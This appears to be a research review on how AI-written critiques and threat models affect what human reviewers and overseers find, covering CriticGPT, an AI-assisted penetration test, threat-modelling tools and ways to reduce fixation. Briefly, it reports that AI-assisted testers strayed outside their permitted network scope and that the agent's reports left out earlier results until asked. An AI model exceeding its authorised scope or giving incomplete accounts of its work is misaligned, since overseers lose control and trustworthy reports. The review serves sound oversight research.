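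Raters preferred critiques that people wrote with CriticGPT to those that people wrote alone in 60% of comparisons. The assisted critiques were also substantially more comprehensive, meaning they were less likely to omit a clear and severe problem, but they were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own critiques. People made the critiques more accurate by removing many of the bugs that CriticGPT had invented. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added new ones.

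This result would follow if people who started from the critique found few of the bugs it omitted, or if they found some but deleted a similar number of real bugs from CriticGPT's list. The paper does not separate these two explanations. It also does not report how often the unaided contractors found the bugs that CriticGPT missed, so the low number of additions could simply mean that those bugs were hard to find. When designing the training, the researchers chose to plant bugs partly because contractors might struggle to notice important issues that a critique had missed.

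CriticGPT also helped much less on hard problems. In a separate experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming contest problem was correct, without running the code. The model's critiques made no significant difference because the model could not spot the bugs either, and the contractors did not make up for what it missed.

Saunders and colleagues published their data, including the critiques that each worker saw, copied and wrote. The data should make it possible to compare how often assisted and unaided workers found the deliberate flaw when none of the model's eight critiques mentioned it. That would directly test whether AI critiques narrow what people find, though only for summaries of articles and a model from 2022.

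### When a review reminds and when it confines

A prior review is most likely to remind people of something when it names a kind of problem they would not otherwise have looked for. In the 2020 experiment, such a comment multiplied detection of the unusual bug by five, while a comment about an ordinary bug had little effect. This fits the design research on expansive examples. For the invoice agent, a thirteenth entry about forgery would probably prompt nothing new, but a single entry about paying the wrong amount when a currency service responds slowly might prompt the reviewer to ask what happens when the bank responds slowly.

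Reviewers seem more likely to confine themselves to what the AI found when its review is long, covers familiar problems and becomes the document they have to finish. ChatGPT's reviews and the draft with twelve attacks both fit that description. The evidence for this half of the contrast is weaker, because nobody has varied the length of a review while keeping its content and the reviewer's task the same. An experiment could give reviewers either two or twelve entries from the same threat model, then ask half of each group to edit the list and the other half to write their own.

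Both effects could occur in the same review. A draft might remind an overseer of one neglected kind of hazard while taking up the time they would have spent looking for several others. The gaps in a threat model may also be easier to overlook than the gaps in these code reviews. A code reviewer can still see the lines without comments, which may prompt them to keep reading. An overseer of a frontier model has no equivalent file to read, since many of the model's hazards depend on who uses it and what they connect it to. However, an overseer with days for the work and explicit instructions to look for omissions might do better than a developer with under an hour.

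## What do security and safety analysts find when AI supplies the threats?

Security and safety analysts look for ways a whole system could fail or be attacked, which is closer to an overseer's job than code review is. No published study appears to compare how often analysts find the hazards that an AI draft omits when they have the draft and when they don't. The closest large experiment gave people an AI agent instead of a draft.

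### Forty testers and one network

A penetration tester attacks a computer system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 testers and paired them mainly by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use an AI agent (Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), while the other could not use any language model. Each tester had eight hours and a copy of the same network. The researchers checked each reported finding against the evidence and removed duplicates, and security experts rated how serious each one was.

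| | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per tester (average) | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Findings per tester (median) | 14 | 2 |
| High-severity or critical findings per tester (average) | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Different findings across the group | 104 | 62 |
| Findings that the other group did not make | 58 | 16 |
| Testers with a finding on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

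The assisted tester made more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs. Serious findings more than doubled, though minor ones rose faster.

These counts combine what the tester and the agent found, so they can't show whether the testers' own search got worse. When the researchers ran the agent alone on the same network, it produced 22 findings, more than the average assisted tester. But it never got beyond the outer part of the network, whereas 13 of the 20 assisted testers did.

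The agent also created a hazard, because fifteen assisted testers strayed outside the part of the network they had permission to test, compared with two unassisted testers.

### How findings can multiply while routes converge

Of the 13 assisted testers who reached internal machines, 12 got in through the same web application. Only three unassisted testers got that far, and two of them went through a network gateway. No assisted tester got in that way. Only one had the agent try it, and when the attempt failed, the agent got in through the web application instead.

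Each person can get much further even as their routes become more alike. Suppose an agent knows one good way into a building and shows it to twenty inspectors. Most of them get in, including many who would have failed alone, and each then finds faults in the rooms inside. Their reports are longer, but nearly all describe the same door. The owner benefits from the longer reports, and loses only if nobody tried the other doors.

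The findings overlapped too. The assisted group made 2.7 times as many findings as the unassisted group, but only 1.7 times as many different ones. Some overlap is unavoidable, because people who find more will more often find the same things. Seven assisted testers made about as many findings as all twenty unassisted testers, so a fairer test would count the different findings made by seven randomly chosen assisted testers and compare that number with the unassisted group's 62. Yu and colleagues do not report this count.

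The web application may also have been the easiest way in for anyone, and three successful unassisted testers are too few to rule that out. However, Deng and colleagues found that separate runs of one model tended to produce the same first product ideas, which is an independent reason to expect convergence.

Of the 16 findings that only unassisted testers made, ten were of high severity and one was critical. Some of the 16 may be exclusive to that group by chance, because a finding made by only one person in 40 has to fall in one group or the other, even if the agent has no effect on where people look. The top unassisted tester earned nearly 30% of that group's total points, so a few strong testers may also account for many of the 16. Still, a company that gave every tester this agent would have missed the 11 high-severity and critical findings.

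### Beyond what the agent found alone

The published counts allow a rough comparison of what each group found that the agent missed when it worked alone. The 40 testers and the agent's solo run produced 128 different findings, and the testers made 120 of them. The agent made 22 on its own, 14 of which the testers also made, so it missed 106. The assisted group made at least 90 of those 106, and the unassisted group made at most 62.

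This is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that working with an AI limits a group to what the AI would have found alone. But the comparison doesn't show how often people find hazards that an AI has omitted, because the testers never saw the solo run's results and the agent did much of the searching in their sessions too. Many of the 90 may be weaknesses that the agent found on another attempt or after a hint from the tester.

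### Steering an agent and reading a draft

Working with an agent is probably more helpful than reading a draft. The agent saved testers time by carrying out tests, whereas a draft takes time to check. It also changed its suggestions as results came in. Testers got clear feedback too, because they either reached a machine or didn't. A reviewer who thinks of the invoice agent's duplicate payments gets no such confirmation from a document. AI-drafted threat models are therefore unlikely to produce as large a gain. The convergence might still occur, because five reviewers with drafts from one model also share a source.

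The session records suggest how convergence can happen. Testers intervened 1,131 times. The agent continued on its current path after 65% of these interventions, switched to a different one after 31%, and added a new path while keeping the old one after only 4%. Testers often steered by choosing among targets the agent had reported, much as a reviewer might rank the entries in a draft without adding any.

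When the agent reported that it had run out of options, one tester accepted this and stopped. Another told it to search more broadly, and the agent then reached the internal network. Two cases are weak evidence, but the first is a plausible example of presumed completeness. A threat model that ends with "no further threats identified" could likewise lead a reviewer to stop looking.

In two sessions, the agent's written reports also left out results from earlier in the test until the tester asked the agent to check. These omissions were easy to repair because the agent had kept notes, but there would be no notes to check for a hazard that no one had thought of.

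Yu and colleagues studied one network and one model, and half of the unassisted testers made about two findings or fewer. People who find so little alone have the most to gain from help. An expert overseer may be more like the unassisted tester who outscored everyone, and the averages are a poor guide to what such a person would gain or lose.

### Judging the threats on a list

In other experiments, people judge which threats on a finished list are real. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) reports a pilot with 41 master's students. Each student read about two routine software tasks and judged ten proposed threats for each. Half of the threats were real, and the researchers had made up the rest. Some students could ask ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) about each threat, and some received a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system.

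| Average per student | No aid | Diagram | AI | Diagram and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats accepted (of 10) | 7.4 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| False threats accepted (of 10) | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Correct judgments (of 20) | 14.3 | 12.5 | 14.7 | 10.7 |

The last row follows from the other two. Students with AI advice accepted more real threats, but also more false ones. The advice barely changed the number of correct judgments among students without a diagram, and lowered it among students with one. It seems to have made students more willing to call any threat real, but no better at telling real threats from false ones.

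Everyone in the AI groups took the model's first answer. Most were new to security, and each group had only about ten students, so the differences are tentative. Shostack + Friends Blog suggests that people might defer in this way because language models sound confident, which is persuasive, and because their output is tedious, so readers get bored and judge it less carefully.

Mbaka and Tuma planned to repeat the experiment with practitioners, but no results appear to have been published. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a later experiment with 98 students that tested diagrams without AI. Students who also had a second type of diagram rated the data flow diagram as more useful, but it did not significantly improve their judgments.

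Judging listed threats is a different task from finding omitted ones. A student in the pilot could have judged all 20 threats correctly without thinking of a new one. Similarly, AI advice might help reviewers judge the twelve attacks in the invoice agent's draft, but they might still overlook the slow bank server. The pilot is relevant to finding omitted threats mainly because reviewers who accept false threats spend time on problems that don't exist, which leaves less time to look for what the draft missed.

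### Listing harms after seeing AI examples

Experiments on tools for foreseeing harm are more relevant, because participants have to list the harms themselves. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool for people building AI products. The tool suggests how others might use the product, whom each use would affect and how it might harm them.

Forty-two Google employees first had ten minutes to list harms from an AI that shortens emails. They then spent up to 25 minutes on an AI that detects toxic text, using the full tool, a simpler version, or a written guide with questions and 20 categories of harm. Finally, they had ten minutes to list, without help, harms from an AI that summarises articles.

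People who had used the full tool listed an average of 2.4 more harms in the final task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. People who had used the written guide showed almost no change, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the gains. Raters who did not know which aid people had used judged the harms no more or less likely or severe on average, but they agreed with one another only slightly.

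The tool also seems to have changed how people searched. At first, most started from ways the AI could malfunction. Later, more started from who would use it and for what. They also paid more attention to misuse and to harms that lead to further harms. Someone who approached the invoice agent this way might picture a small supplier waiting for money and ask what could delay or repeat the payment.

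*Farsight* counts against any general claim that AI examples narrow what people think of. However, participants listed harms for the article summariser without first seeing AI-written ones for it, so they had no draft to stay close to. The experiment also compared the number of harms but not their variety. Reading an AI's threat model for the invoice agent might make a reviewer better at finding threats in the next system, but still make them more likely to miss duplicate payments in the invoice agent.

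AI examples may also prompt people to add to the same list. The tool suggested that moderators might use the toxicity detector to find abuse and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. One participant connected the two and added that moderators could face death threats from those groups. The study does not report how many such additions people made, or how many they would have made without the tool.

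Stories may help too. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports that stories broadened the range of benefits and harms that people named in a 45-person study. The paper also reports a similar pattern in a survey where a language model imitated participants, but that is weak evidence of how people respond.

In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) had 21 people draw their own risk assessment of an AI product, then revise it after a tool showed them relevant past incidents. Participants rated their revised assessments higher on all 11 measures, including completeness. The study had no comparison group, and people's ratings of their own work can't show that they found more risks.

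The participants' criticisms of the tool are more informative. The tool compared products with incidents on eight features, such as the type of technology and the intended users. Participants raised considerations that these features did not cover, and the researchers added 13 more features, including vulnerable groups, legal jurisdiction and existing safeguards. People can therefore notice gaps in an AI system's framework, at least when they have already set out their own and someone asks for feedback. The study cannot show whether they would have noticed fewer gaps if they had seen the tool first.

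### Lists made separately

In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) wrote incomplete sentences about how an AI system's mistake might harm a particular person. They had crowd workers and GPT-3 complete the sentences separately, then sorted the answers into kinds of harm.

| Kinds of harm per affected group (average) | People | GPT-3 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication compliance | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
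| Content moderation | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Disease diagnosis | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Loan applications | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

The combined answers covered 22% to 36% more kinds of harm than the better of the two sources alone. Part of this gain comes from having twice as many answers, because each source completed every sentence three times. Six answers from people alone might also have covered more kinds of harm than three answers did.

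But GPT-3 wrote more about poor service, lost opportunities and well-being, while people wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and how AI portrays social groups. GPT-3 is obsolete, so a current model may have different gaps. The result still somewhat supports the parallel order for lists of harms, although the crowd workers were not trained reviewers and did not have to search for harms on their own.

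### Hazard analysis with a fixed procedure

Safety engineers often use a procedure to decide where to look for hazards. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to each part of a process. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component could fail and what would follow.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the four steps of STPA, the method that looks for harm from interactions as well as from broken parts. Engineers first define the losses and hazards to avoid, then draw a diagram of what controls what in the system. Next, they ask how each control action could be unsafe. It might not happen when it should, happen when it shouldn't, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or stop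 too soon. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

These questions could lead a reviewer to the duplicate payments, because paying an invoice is a control action and the agent takes it a second time when it shouldn't. Working through the procedure also gives a reviewer prompts that do not come from the AI's draft, which may help the reviewer avoid following the draft too closely.

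The drawback is the amount of work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. So in their software, a language model writes the unsafe actions and scenarios after people have defined the hazards and drawn the diagram. An engineer then dismisses incorrect entries and adds missing ones. The researchers hope the model will offset the engineer's confirmation bias, but they set out to measure how many of its entries an engineer would accept, not how many omissions the engineer would find.

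Two earlier evaluations they cite, both of older models, found that about half or fewer of the AI's outputs were correct. At that rate, an engineer with 320 scenarios would have to reject about 160 or more before the list was usable, and might have little time left to look for anything missing. The model could also miss anything left out of the engineer's diagram.

### What AI threat lists leave out

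Recent models cover most of the security flaws in test systems. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) gave their own GPT-5-based tool the designs of two deliberately flawed applications. The tool's best results covered 65 of the 70 known flaws, compared with 39 for Microsoft's conventional threat-modelling tool. A draft that complete would leave a reviewer far fewer omissions to find than the invoice agent's draft.

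The scoring was lenient in some ways. A flaw counted as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it possible, and irrelevant threats did not lower the score. Flaws planted for security training are also likely to be familiar. The result provides little evidence about accidents that need no attacker, such as the duplicate payments.

Results also varied with the material the tool received. On the larger application, three set-ups covered 46, 54 and 52 of the 63 known flaws. Merging the lists from the last two raised the total to 58. If the merged list is just the two lists combined, they had 48 flaws in common, and the frog-pond calculation from the first section gives an estimated total of 54 × 52 / 48, or about 58.5 flaws. By that estimate, almost nothing is left to find, but five known flaws are on neither list. An estimate that low is expected when both lists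 come from one model.

AI graders could overlook the threats that an AI-written threat model leaves out. *ThreatForest* (2026), which uses a panel of language models to evaluate AI-written threat models, acknowledges that these graders can share blind spots with the model that wrote the threats.

Some omissions are only partial. In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026), an AI produced 12 threats for a system whose hidden reference list had 11. The AI's list covered five of those 11 well and the other six partly. The paper concludes that the main weakness was "framing rather than recall". A reviewer could find a partial omission harder to notice than a complete one. For example, an entry called "payment errors" might seem to cover duplicate payments but lead a reviewer to check only that each amount is correct.

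Models can also stop at the first consequence of a threat. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested whether models could sort threats to 5G mobile networks into standard categories. Almost all of them classified eavesdropping on one connection as an information leak but missed that it could also lead to impersonation and tampering. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, found that larger models generally did better at this kind of sorting, but not consistently enough to be reliable. Sorting a given threat is easier to score than finding one, but a model that sorts badly may still list the right threats.

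AI tools also seem to lack expert knowledge. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with lists by novices and experts. The tools did especially badly on the threats that experts listed. The way a tool prompted its model mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability, so a better model may not be enough to fix this. Verreydt and colleagues give examples of what tools produce instead. ChatGPT warned of attackers who repeatedly guess login data and recommended the usual limits on login attempts. Another tool listed the logging of login attempts as a threat, although it is a safeguard.

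An AI's list of threats can look balanced and still have large gaps. The tool in *AegisShield* (2025) writes exactly three threats for each of six standard categories, 18 in all, whereas the expert case studies had many more threats in some categories than in others. If a system has seven serious threats of one kind, a list with three per category omits at least four of them. The tool's threat descriptions were also shorter than the experts', with a median of 13 words against 21, so they give a reviewer fewer details that might bring missing threats to mind.

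## Which interventions reduce fixation once a draft has been seen?

Reviewers have often read the AI's draft before anyone asks how it might affect them. Design researchers and psychologists have tried several ways to help people move away from an example they have already seen, including warnings, lists of alternatives and breaks. No published experiment appears to have tried any of these on people looking for hazards that an AI draft omits, so the versions suggested here for the invoice agent's reviewer are untested.

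### Warnings

In *Following the wrong footsteps* (Chrysikou and Weisberg, 2005), telling students not to reproduce an example's faults reduced fixation, but these students were thinking aloud, which may have made them unusually careful. A second experiment tested 60 people who did not think aloud. They also tended to follow the flawed example, and the instruction again reduced this tendency, so thinking aloud can't explain all of the benefit.

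Other warnings have failed, including Jansson and Smith's ban on straws. Neroni and Crilly (2020) list more successes and failures in *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation*. In 1942, Luchins gave people a series of puzzles that needed the same long method, then one with a much simpler solution. Telling some groups "don't be blind" reduced the tendency to stick with the long method by about 55%. But in 2007, Perttula and Sipilä told people not to reproduce the examples they saw, and found no benefit. In 1993, Smith and two colleagues told one group that examples like the ones it had seen restrict creativity, and added, "Try NOT to restrict your ideas." That didn't reduce copying either.

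People may fixate on a document even when they read it to avoid repeating it. Koh and De Lessio reported in 2018 that designers who read patents to avoid infringing them could still fixate on what they read.

Luchins's warning may have worked because his puzzles, unlike a search for omitted hazards, had a better answer that people could recognise once they looked for it.

Someone could point out an assumption that a draft's entries share, even though no warning can list the hazards the draft omits. A colleague who skimmed the invoice agent's threat model might write, "All twelve entries involve an attacker. What could go wrong without one?" That would take a minute and might help the reviewer think of the slow bank server. But the colleague has to spot the pattern, and both people could miss a subtler assumption, such as that the order database is always correct.

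### Showing people their own fixation

Neroni and Crilly suspected that warnings often fail because people accept that fixation is common but don't expect it to happen to them. They recruited 168 university students online and analysed results from the 109 who completed the tasks properly. One group solved puzzles about measuring out liquid with three jars. Five needed the same long sequence of steps, and a sixth could be solved that way or more simply. The researchers then pointed out the simpler solution, asked whether participants had noticed it, and explained fixation. Another group read a lecture about the same puzzles and had to answer five questions about fixation correctly before continuing. A control group did arithmetic.

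Everyone then traced words through grids of letters. The first six grids could be solved only by the same long path, the next by either that path or a shorter one, and the last only by the shorter one.

| | Saw their own fixation | Read about fixation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the long path when a shorter one existed | 72% | 94% | 92% |
| Solved the grid that had only the shorter path | 33% | 26% | 18% |
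| Thought that knowing about fixation could help them avoid it | 94% | 63% | – |

The lecture made no detectable difference, although everyone who read it had passed the quiz. A training course on fixation may likewise produce overseers who can define it but still fixate.

Seeing their own behaviour helped people, but nearly three quarters still took the long path, and the differences on the last grid could be due to chance. The people in that group had also practised on a puzzle with a hidden shortcut. They may have learned to look for shortcuts, the skill the grids tested, without getting better at resisting fixation in other tasks.

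An organisation could adapt the method by using an old case. Before starting on the invoice agent, the reviewer would check an AI-written threat model for another system, which later had an accident whose cause was missing from the draft. The reviewer would then find out whether they had missed that cause too. The lesson might be too narrow, since someone who overlooked a power cut in the exercise may learn only to check the next system for power cuts.

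Professional designers seem to learn from their own experiences of fixation in a similar way. The University of Cambridge's *Thinking inside the box* describes a study which concluded that reflecting on past episodes of fixation is the most effective guard against new ones. That conclusion is based on designers' accounts of their work, and people can misjudge what has influenced them.

### Categories, analogies and other viewpoints

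Researchers can give people other material to work with instead of telling them what to avoid. *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception* (Linsey, Tseng and colleagues, 2010) reports a test of this at a workshop on design research. It analyses peanut-shelling machines designed by 31 people, mostly engineering academics, whom Viswanathan and Linsey later compared with students. Nine received only the brief, and 12 also saw the flawed petrol-powered press. The other ten saw the press along with a description of what the machine had to do, some analogies, a list of energy sources and a rough calculation.

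| Measure | Effect of adding the materials | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | More | Not significant |
| Share of the example's features reused | Lower | 0.08 |
| Share of designs with a petrol engine | Lower | About 0.08 |
| Number of energy sources used | Higher | 0.09 |

A p-value of 0.08 means that a difference at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if the materials had no effect. These results are only suggestive, although Linsey and colleagues describe the benefit as clear. The four measures all point the same way, but they come from the same 22 people, so they aren't separate confirmations.

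The materials also contained some of the answers. People who have a list of energy sources can use more of them by working through the list, and many of the analogies people reported came directly from the materials. People who had seen only the brief still had the most ideas on average. The materials may have mainly widened the range of energy sources people considered, without restoring all the ideas they lost after seeing the example.

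That would be a drawback for a designer who wants originality, but it could suit a hazard reviewer, who needs coverage. The counterpart would be a list of categories that the draft doesn't cover. For the invoice agent, it might include slow or failed connections, mistakes by staff, changes to tax rules and errors in the order database. "Slow or failed connections" would give the reviewer a strong hint about the duplicate payment. The categories should come from a source such as past accidents or a standard method like STPA, not from the model that wrote the draft, because the model may leave the same gap in both documents.

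An analogy could help reviewers find a hazard that no category covers. For instance, a nurse might give a second dose of a drug because the hospital's computer was slow to record the first. A reviewer who reads about that case might ask whether a similar delay could lead the agent to pay twice.

Linsey and colleagues cite a study in which information from a distant field helped people only after they had started work on the problem. They also cite one in which people who saw examples from the problem's own field drew fewer analogies from distant fields. A list of twelve payment attacks might therefore make a reviewer less likely to think of an analogy with hospitals, which is a reason for someone else to suggest it. The best time to do so may be after the reviewer has begun looking for gaps.

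Reviewers could also describe the system from another party's viewpoint, for example by writing about a week in the life of a supplier. Deng and colleagues did something similar by giving personas to a language model, but they did not try the personas on people.

Linsey and colleagues also asked whether people could tell how the example had affected them. Both groups that saw it recognised its influence. Those without the extra materials tended to think the influence was good, even though they produced significantly fewer ideas than people who had seen only the brief. Those with the materials were unsure. The groups' answers did not differ significantly, but people who teach and study design still misjudged the effect. Asking overseers whether a draft narrowed their thinking is therefore unlikely to reveal whether it did.

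### Building and testing

Designers who build something may notice problems and possibilities they would miss on paper. Youmans reported in 2011 that people fixated less on an example when they used a physical prototype. The University of Cambridge's account also lists making and testing models among the common factors that prevent fixation.

The software counterpart is to run the system. Testers could connect the invoice agent to a simulated bank and watch what it does. Unlike methods that rely on imagination, a test can reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of.

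But people choose what to test, and fixation can affect that choice. *Studying Design Fixation with a Computer-Based Task* (Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly, 2017) analysed how 36 engineers played a game in which they had to design the cheapest bridge that could carry a train. They could test their designs as often as they liked. Half began with five tasks in which the bridge stood only if it used every available anchor point. The others did the same tasks in a mixed order, beginning with a bridge they could afford only by leaving out some anchor points.

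Four of the tasks could be solved with or without using every anchor point, but using them all cost more than necessary. The engineers who had begun with the five similar bridges used every point in 47% of their attempts at these tasks, compared with 18% for the other engineers. Both groups tested about the same number of designs. An overpriced bridge still carried the train, so engineers whose test succeeded had little reason to look for another approach.

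In the same way, testers who run the draft's twelve attacks against the invoice agent and see them all fail will learn nothing about the slow bank server. They would do better to vary conditions that the draft doesn't mention. If they randomly delayed or interrupted every connection, the agent might pay an invoice twice, even if no one had predicted that failure. Someone would still have to compare the payments with the invoices to notice the error.

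### Taking a break

People often report solving a problem after putting it aside, which psychologists call incubation. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined earlier experiments and found that breaks help. The benefit was greater for tasks with many possible answers than for puzzles that need a single insight, and greater when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand. It was smaller when they spent the break on something mentally demanding.

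*Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, a newer meta-analysis, combined 195 results from 52 studies. It put the average benefit of a break on creative tasks at 0.39 standard deviations (95% interval 0.25 to 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took a break would do better than about 65% of people who did not.

Those averages cover many kinds of task, and most of them don't measure whether a break reduces fixation on an example. In *Give design a break*, Cardoso and Badke-Schaub tested this directly, using the task of designing a device to fetch a book from a high shelf. Eight students saw the picture of the grabber and eight read the description. They sketched for half an hour, spent ten minutes trying to burst one another's balloons, then sketched for another half hour. The table compares them with the students in the earlier experiment, who worked for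 an hour without a break.

| Average per student | Picture, no break | Picture, break | Text, no break | Text, break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 11.4 | 11.4 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Ideas with a hand tool | 4.9 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Ideas that extend the arm | 4.7 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Ideas with a tube or pole | 4.2 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

The break did not reduce fixation on any of these features. Students who read the text and had a break even used the grabber's features more than those who read it and worked straight through. A balloon game is unlikely to have caused this difference. Some students in the earlier text group had avoided reading the description, and with only eight people per group, large differences can arise by chance. The experiment is also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the break.

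A more hopeful result was that, after the break, students who had seen the picture proposed significantly fewer ideas that left the library as it was. Some began to change the library itself instead of designing another tool to carry into it. For the invoice agent's reviewer, the equivalent would be to stop assuming that every hazard needs an attacker. However, whether ideas changed the library was one of six aspects the researchers checked, and on that aspect these students had not been significantly more fixated than students who saw no example. They might also have changed direction in the second half hour without a break.

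A reviewer could put the draft away and resume the review the next day, a much longer break than ten minutes. Sio and Ormerod's findings suggest working on the review for a good while before the break and avoiding other demanding reviews during it. Restarting from the design notes may also help, because reopening the draft would show the reviewer the same twelve attacks again.

### Fewer, rarer or reordered entries

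Changing the examples is another option, although it comes too late for a reviewer who has already read the whole draft. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Sio and colleagues linked fewer and less common examples to more novel ideas, but not to a wider variety of ideas.

Because someone has to check every entry, a hazard reviewer can't simply work from a shorter draft, but two reviewers could divide the work. One would check all twelve attacks, and the other would look for gaps after seeing only the two or three most unusual ones. This would take more time, and the second reviewer might rediscover some familiar attacks, but those are easy to remove afterwards.

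Reordering the entries would take almost no effort. In the bridge game, engineers who were given different kinds of tasks from the start were less likely to settle into one approach. If the invoice agent's draft contained one hazard without an attacker, that hazard might help reviewers more at the top of the list than in twelfth place. The comparison is loose, since the engineers were solving a series of problems rather than reading a list. Reordering also can't help when every entry is of the same kind.

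### Questions built into the tool

Some developers have built requests for additions into the tool that writes the draft. The hazard-analysis program in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* follows 21 written principles. Several of them require it to prompt the engineer, after each major section, for anything to add, remove, change or explain in more detail. The program should also state that it may have missed hazards in particular areas and request further scenarios. It should describe its analysis as incomplete and list its assumptions and the areas it did not cover.

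These principles combine several interventions. A general statement that the analysis is incomplete resembles the warning in the 1978 fault-tree experiment, which did not stop students from underestimating what was missing. A list of uncovered areas looks more promising because it is closer to the categories that Linsey and colleagues supplied. But the program can list only the gaps it detects, so it is least likely to help with the gaps that most need a person's attention.

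An engineer can revise the program's work after each step of the analysis, starting with the list of losses, and this timing may help. For example, an engineer could add "we pay the same bill twice" to the invoice agent's losses after reading only a short list, before seeing dozens of detailed entries. The program could then search for ways that loss might occur.

The paper does not measure whether any of this helps people find more hazards. In its main behavioural experiment, the model answered 20 requests designed to provoke bad practice, such as inventing a safety standard. Adding the 21 principles raised the model's average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. That is a large improvement in the model's answers, but the experiment tested all the principles together, and no engineers answered the requests. The paper also acknowledges that no practising safety engineers have independently scored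 the analyses.

In a simple test of the questions, two groups of engineers could review the same analysis, one with the questions and one without, and judges could count the real hazards each group added. The judges would need to exclude trivial additions, since people who are repeatedly asked for more may write something just to move on.

### The strength of the evidence

The interventions below are ranked by the strength of the evidence that each helps people who have seen an example, not by how useful each would be to a hazard reviewer.

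| Rank | Intervention | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Naming the faults to avoid | Worked in two experiments with 149 people in total, but similar instructions failed elsewhere |
| 2 | Taking a break | Helped with creative tasks across dozens of studies, but not in a small test of design fixation |
| 3 | Showing people their own fixation | Worked in one experiment with 109 people, on puzzles |
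| 4 | Using fewer or rarer examples | Increased novelty across many studies, but not variety |
| 5 | Supplying categories and analogies | Suggestive results from 22 people |
| 6 | Building and testing | Limited experimental evidence, plus designers' own accounts |
| 7 | Giving a general warning | Worked in Luchins's puzzles but failed in two later experiments |
| 8 | Building questions into the tool | No measurement of the effect on people |

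The ranking would probably be quite different for a hazard reviewer. Naming the faults to avoid ranks first, but it is hard to apply when nobody knows what the draft omits. Categories from an independent source and tests under random conditions rank lower, yet they are the most promising because each can bring in a hazard that is missing from the draft and that the reviewer had not thought of. Both can also be added to a review that is already under way, whereas withholding the draft until the reviewer has written a list must be planned in advance.

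## Should reviewers make their own list before they see the AI's?

A company that hasn't yet shown its reviewers the AI's draft can have them list hazards first. The invoice agent's reviewer would then write down ten hazards, including the duplicate payment, before reading about the draft's twelve attacks. Tufano and colleagues recommend a similar order for code, with the AI's review last. No published experiment appears to have compared this order with the reverse among people looking for hazards in an AI system, but researchers have compared the two among writers, crowd workers and doctors. Working before seeing the AI's answer seems to protect some of what people find on their own, but it can also make them ignore good advice.

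### Three ideas before the AI

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to list arguments for a health claim, for example that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The others had to save at least three ideas of their own before opening it.

| Average per person | AI from the start | AI after three ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas submitted | 3.9 | 5.6 |
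| Similarity to the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Seconds spent on the task | 575 | 711 |
| Sense of ownership, from 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The difference in the number of ideas was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063), and the study's design may explain part of it. Both groups had to submit at least three ideas, but people with early access could meet that minimum using only the AI's suggestions. People with late access already had three ideas of their own, so any they took from the AI added to their total. The late-access group submitted 44% more ideas but also worked 24% longer, so its lead in ideas per minute was about 16%.

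The lower similarity is statistically clearer but just as hard to interpret. People could not have copied the three ideas they wrote before seeing the AI's, so those ideas would lower the average similarity even if people copied everything afterwards. The variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether people's feelings explained the extra ideas. In their statistical model, late access increased people's sense of autonomy, which increased their sense of ownership, which increased their confidence in their own creativity. More confident people submitted more ideas. Multiplying the four estimated effects gives the contribution of the whole chain:

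0.983 × 0.632 × 0.366 × 1.603 ≈ 0.36 ideas.

That is only about a fifth of the 1.7 extra ideas. Having more ideas may also have made people more confident, rather than the reverse, because they rated their confidence after the task, partly by saying whether they agreed that they'd had a lot of good ideas.

The experiment gives some reason to think that people keep the ideas they write down first. It doesn't show that they find more of what the AI omits, because the counts combine people's own ideas with the AI's. The task also differed from hazard review. Participants were arguing for a claim, so they could stop after a few good points, while a hazard reviewer has to keep looking for what is missing. Participants also didn't have to worry whether their arguments were factually correct.

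### An ingredient missing from the AI's list

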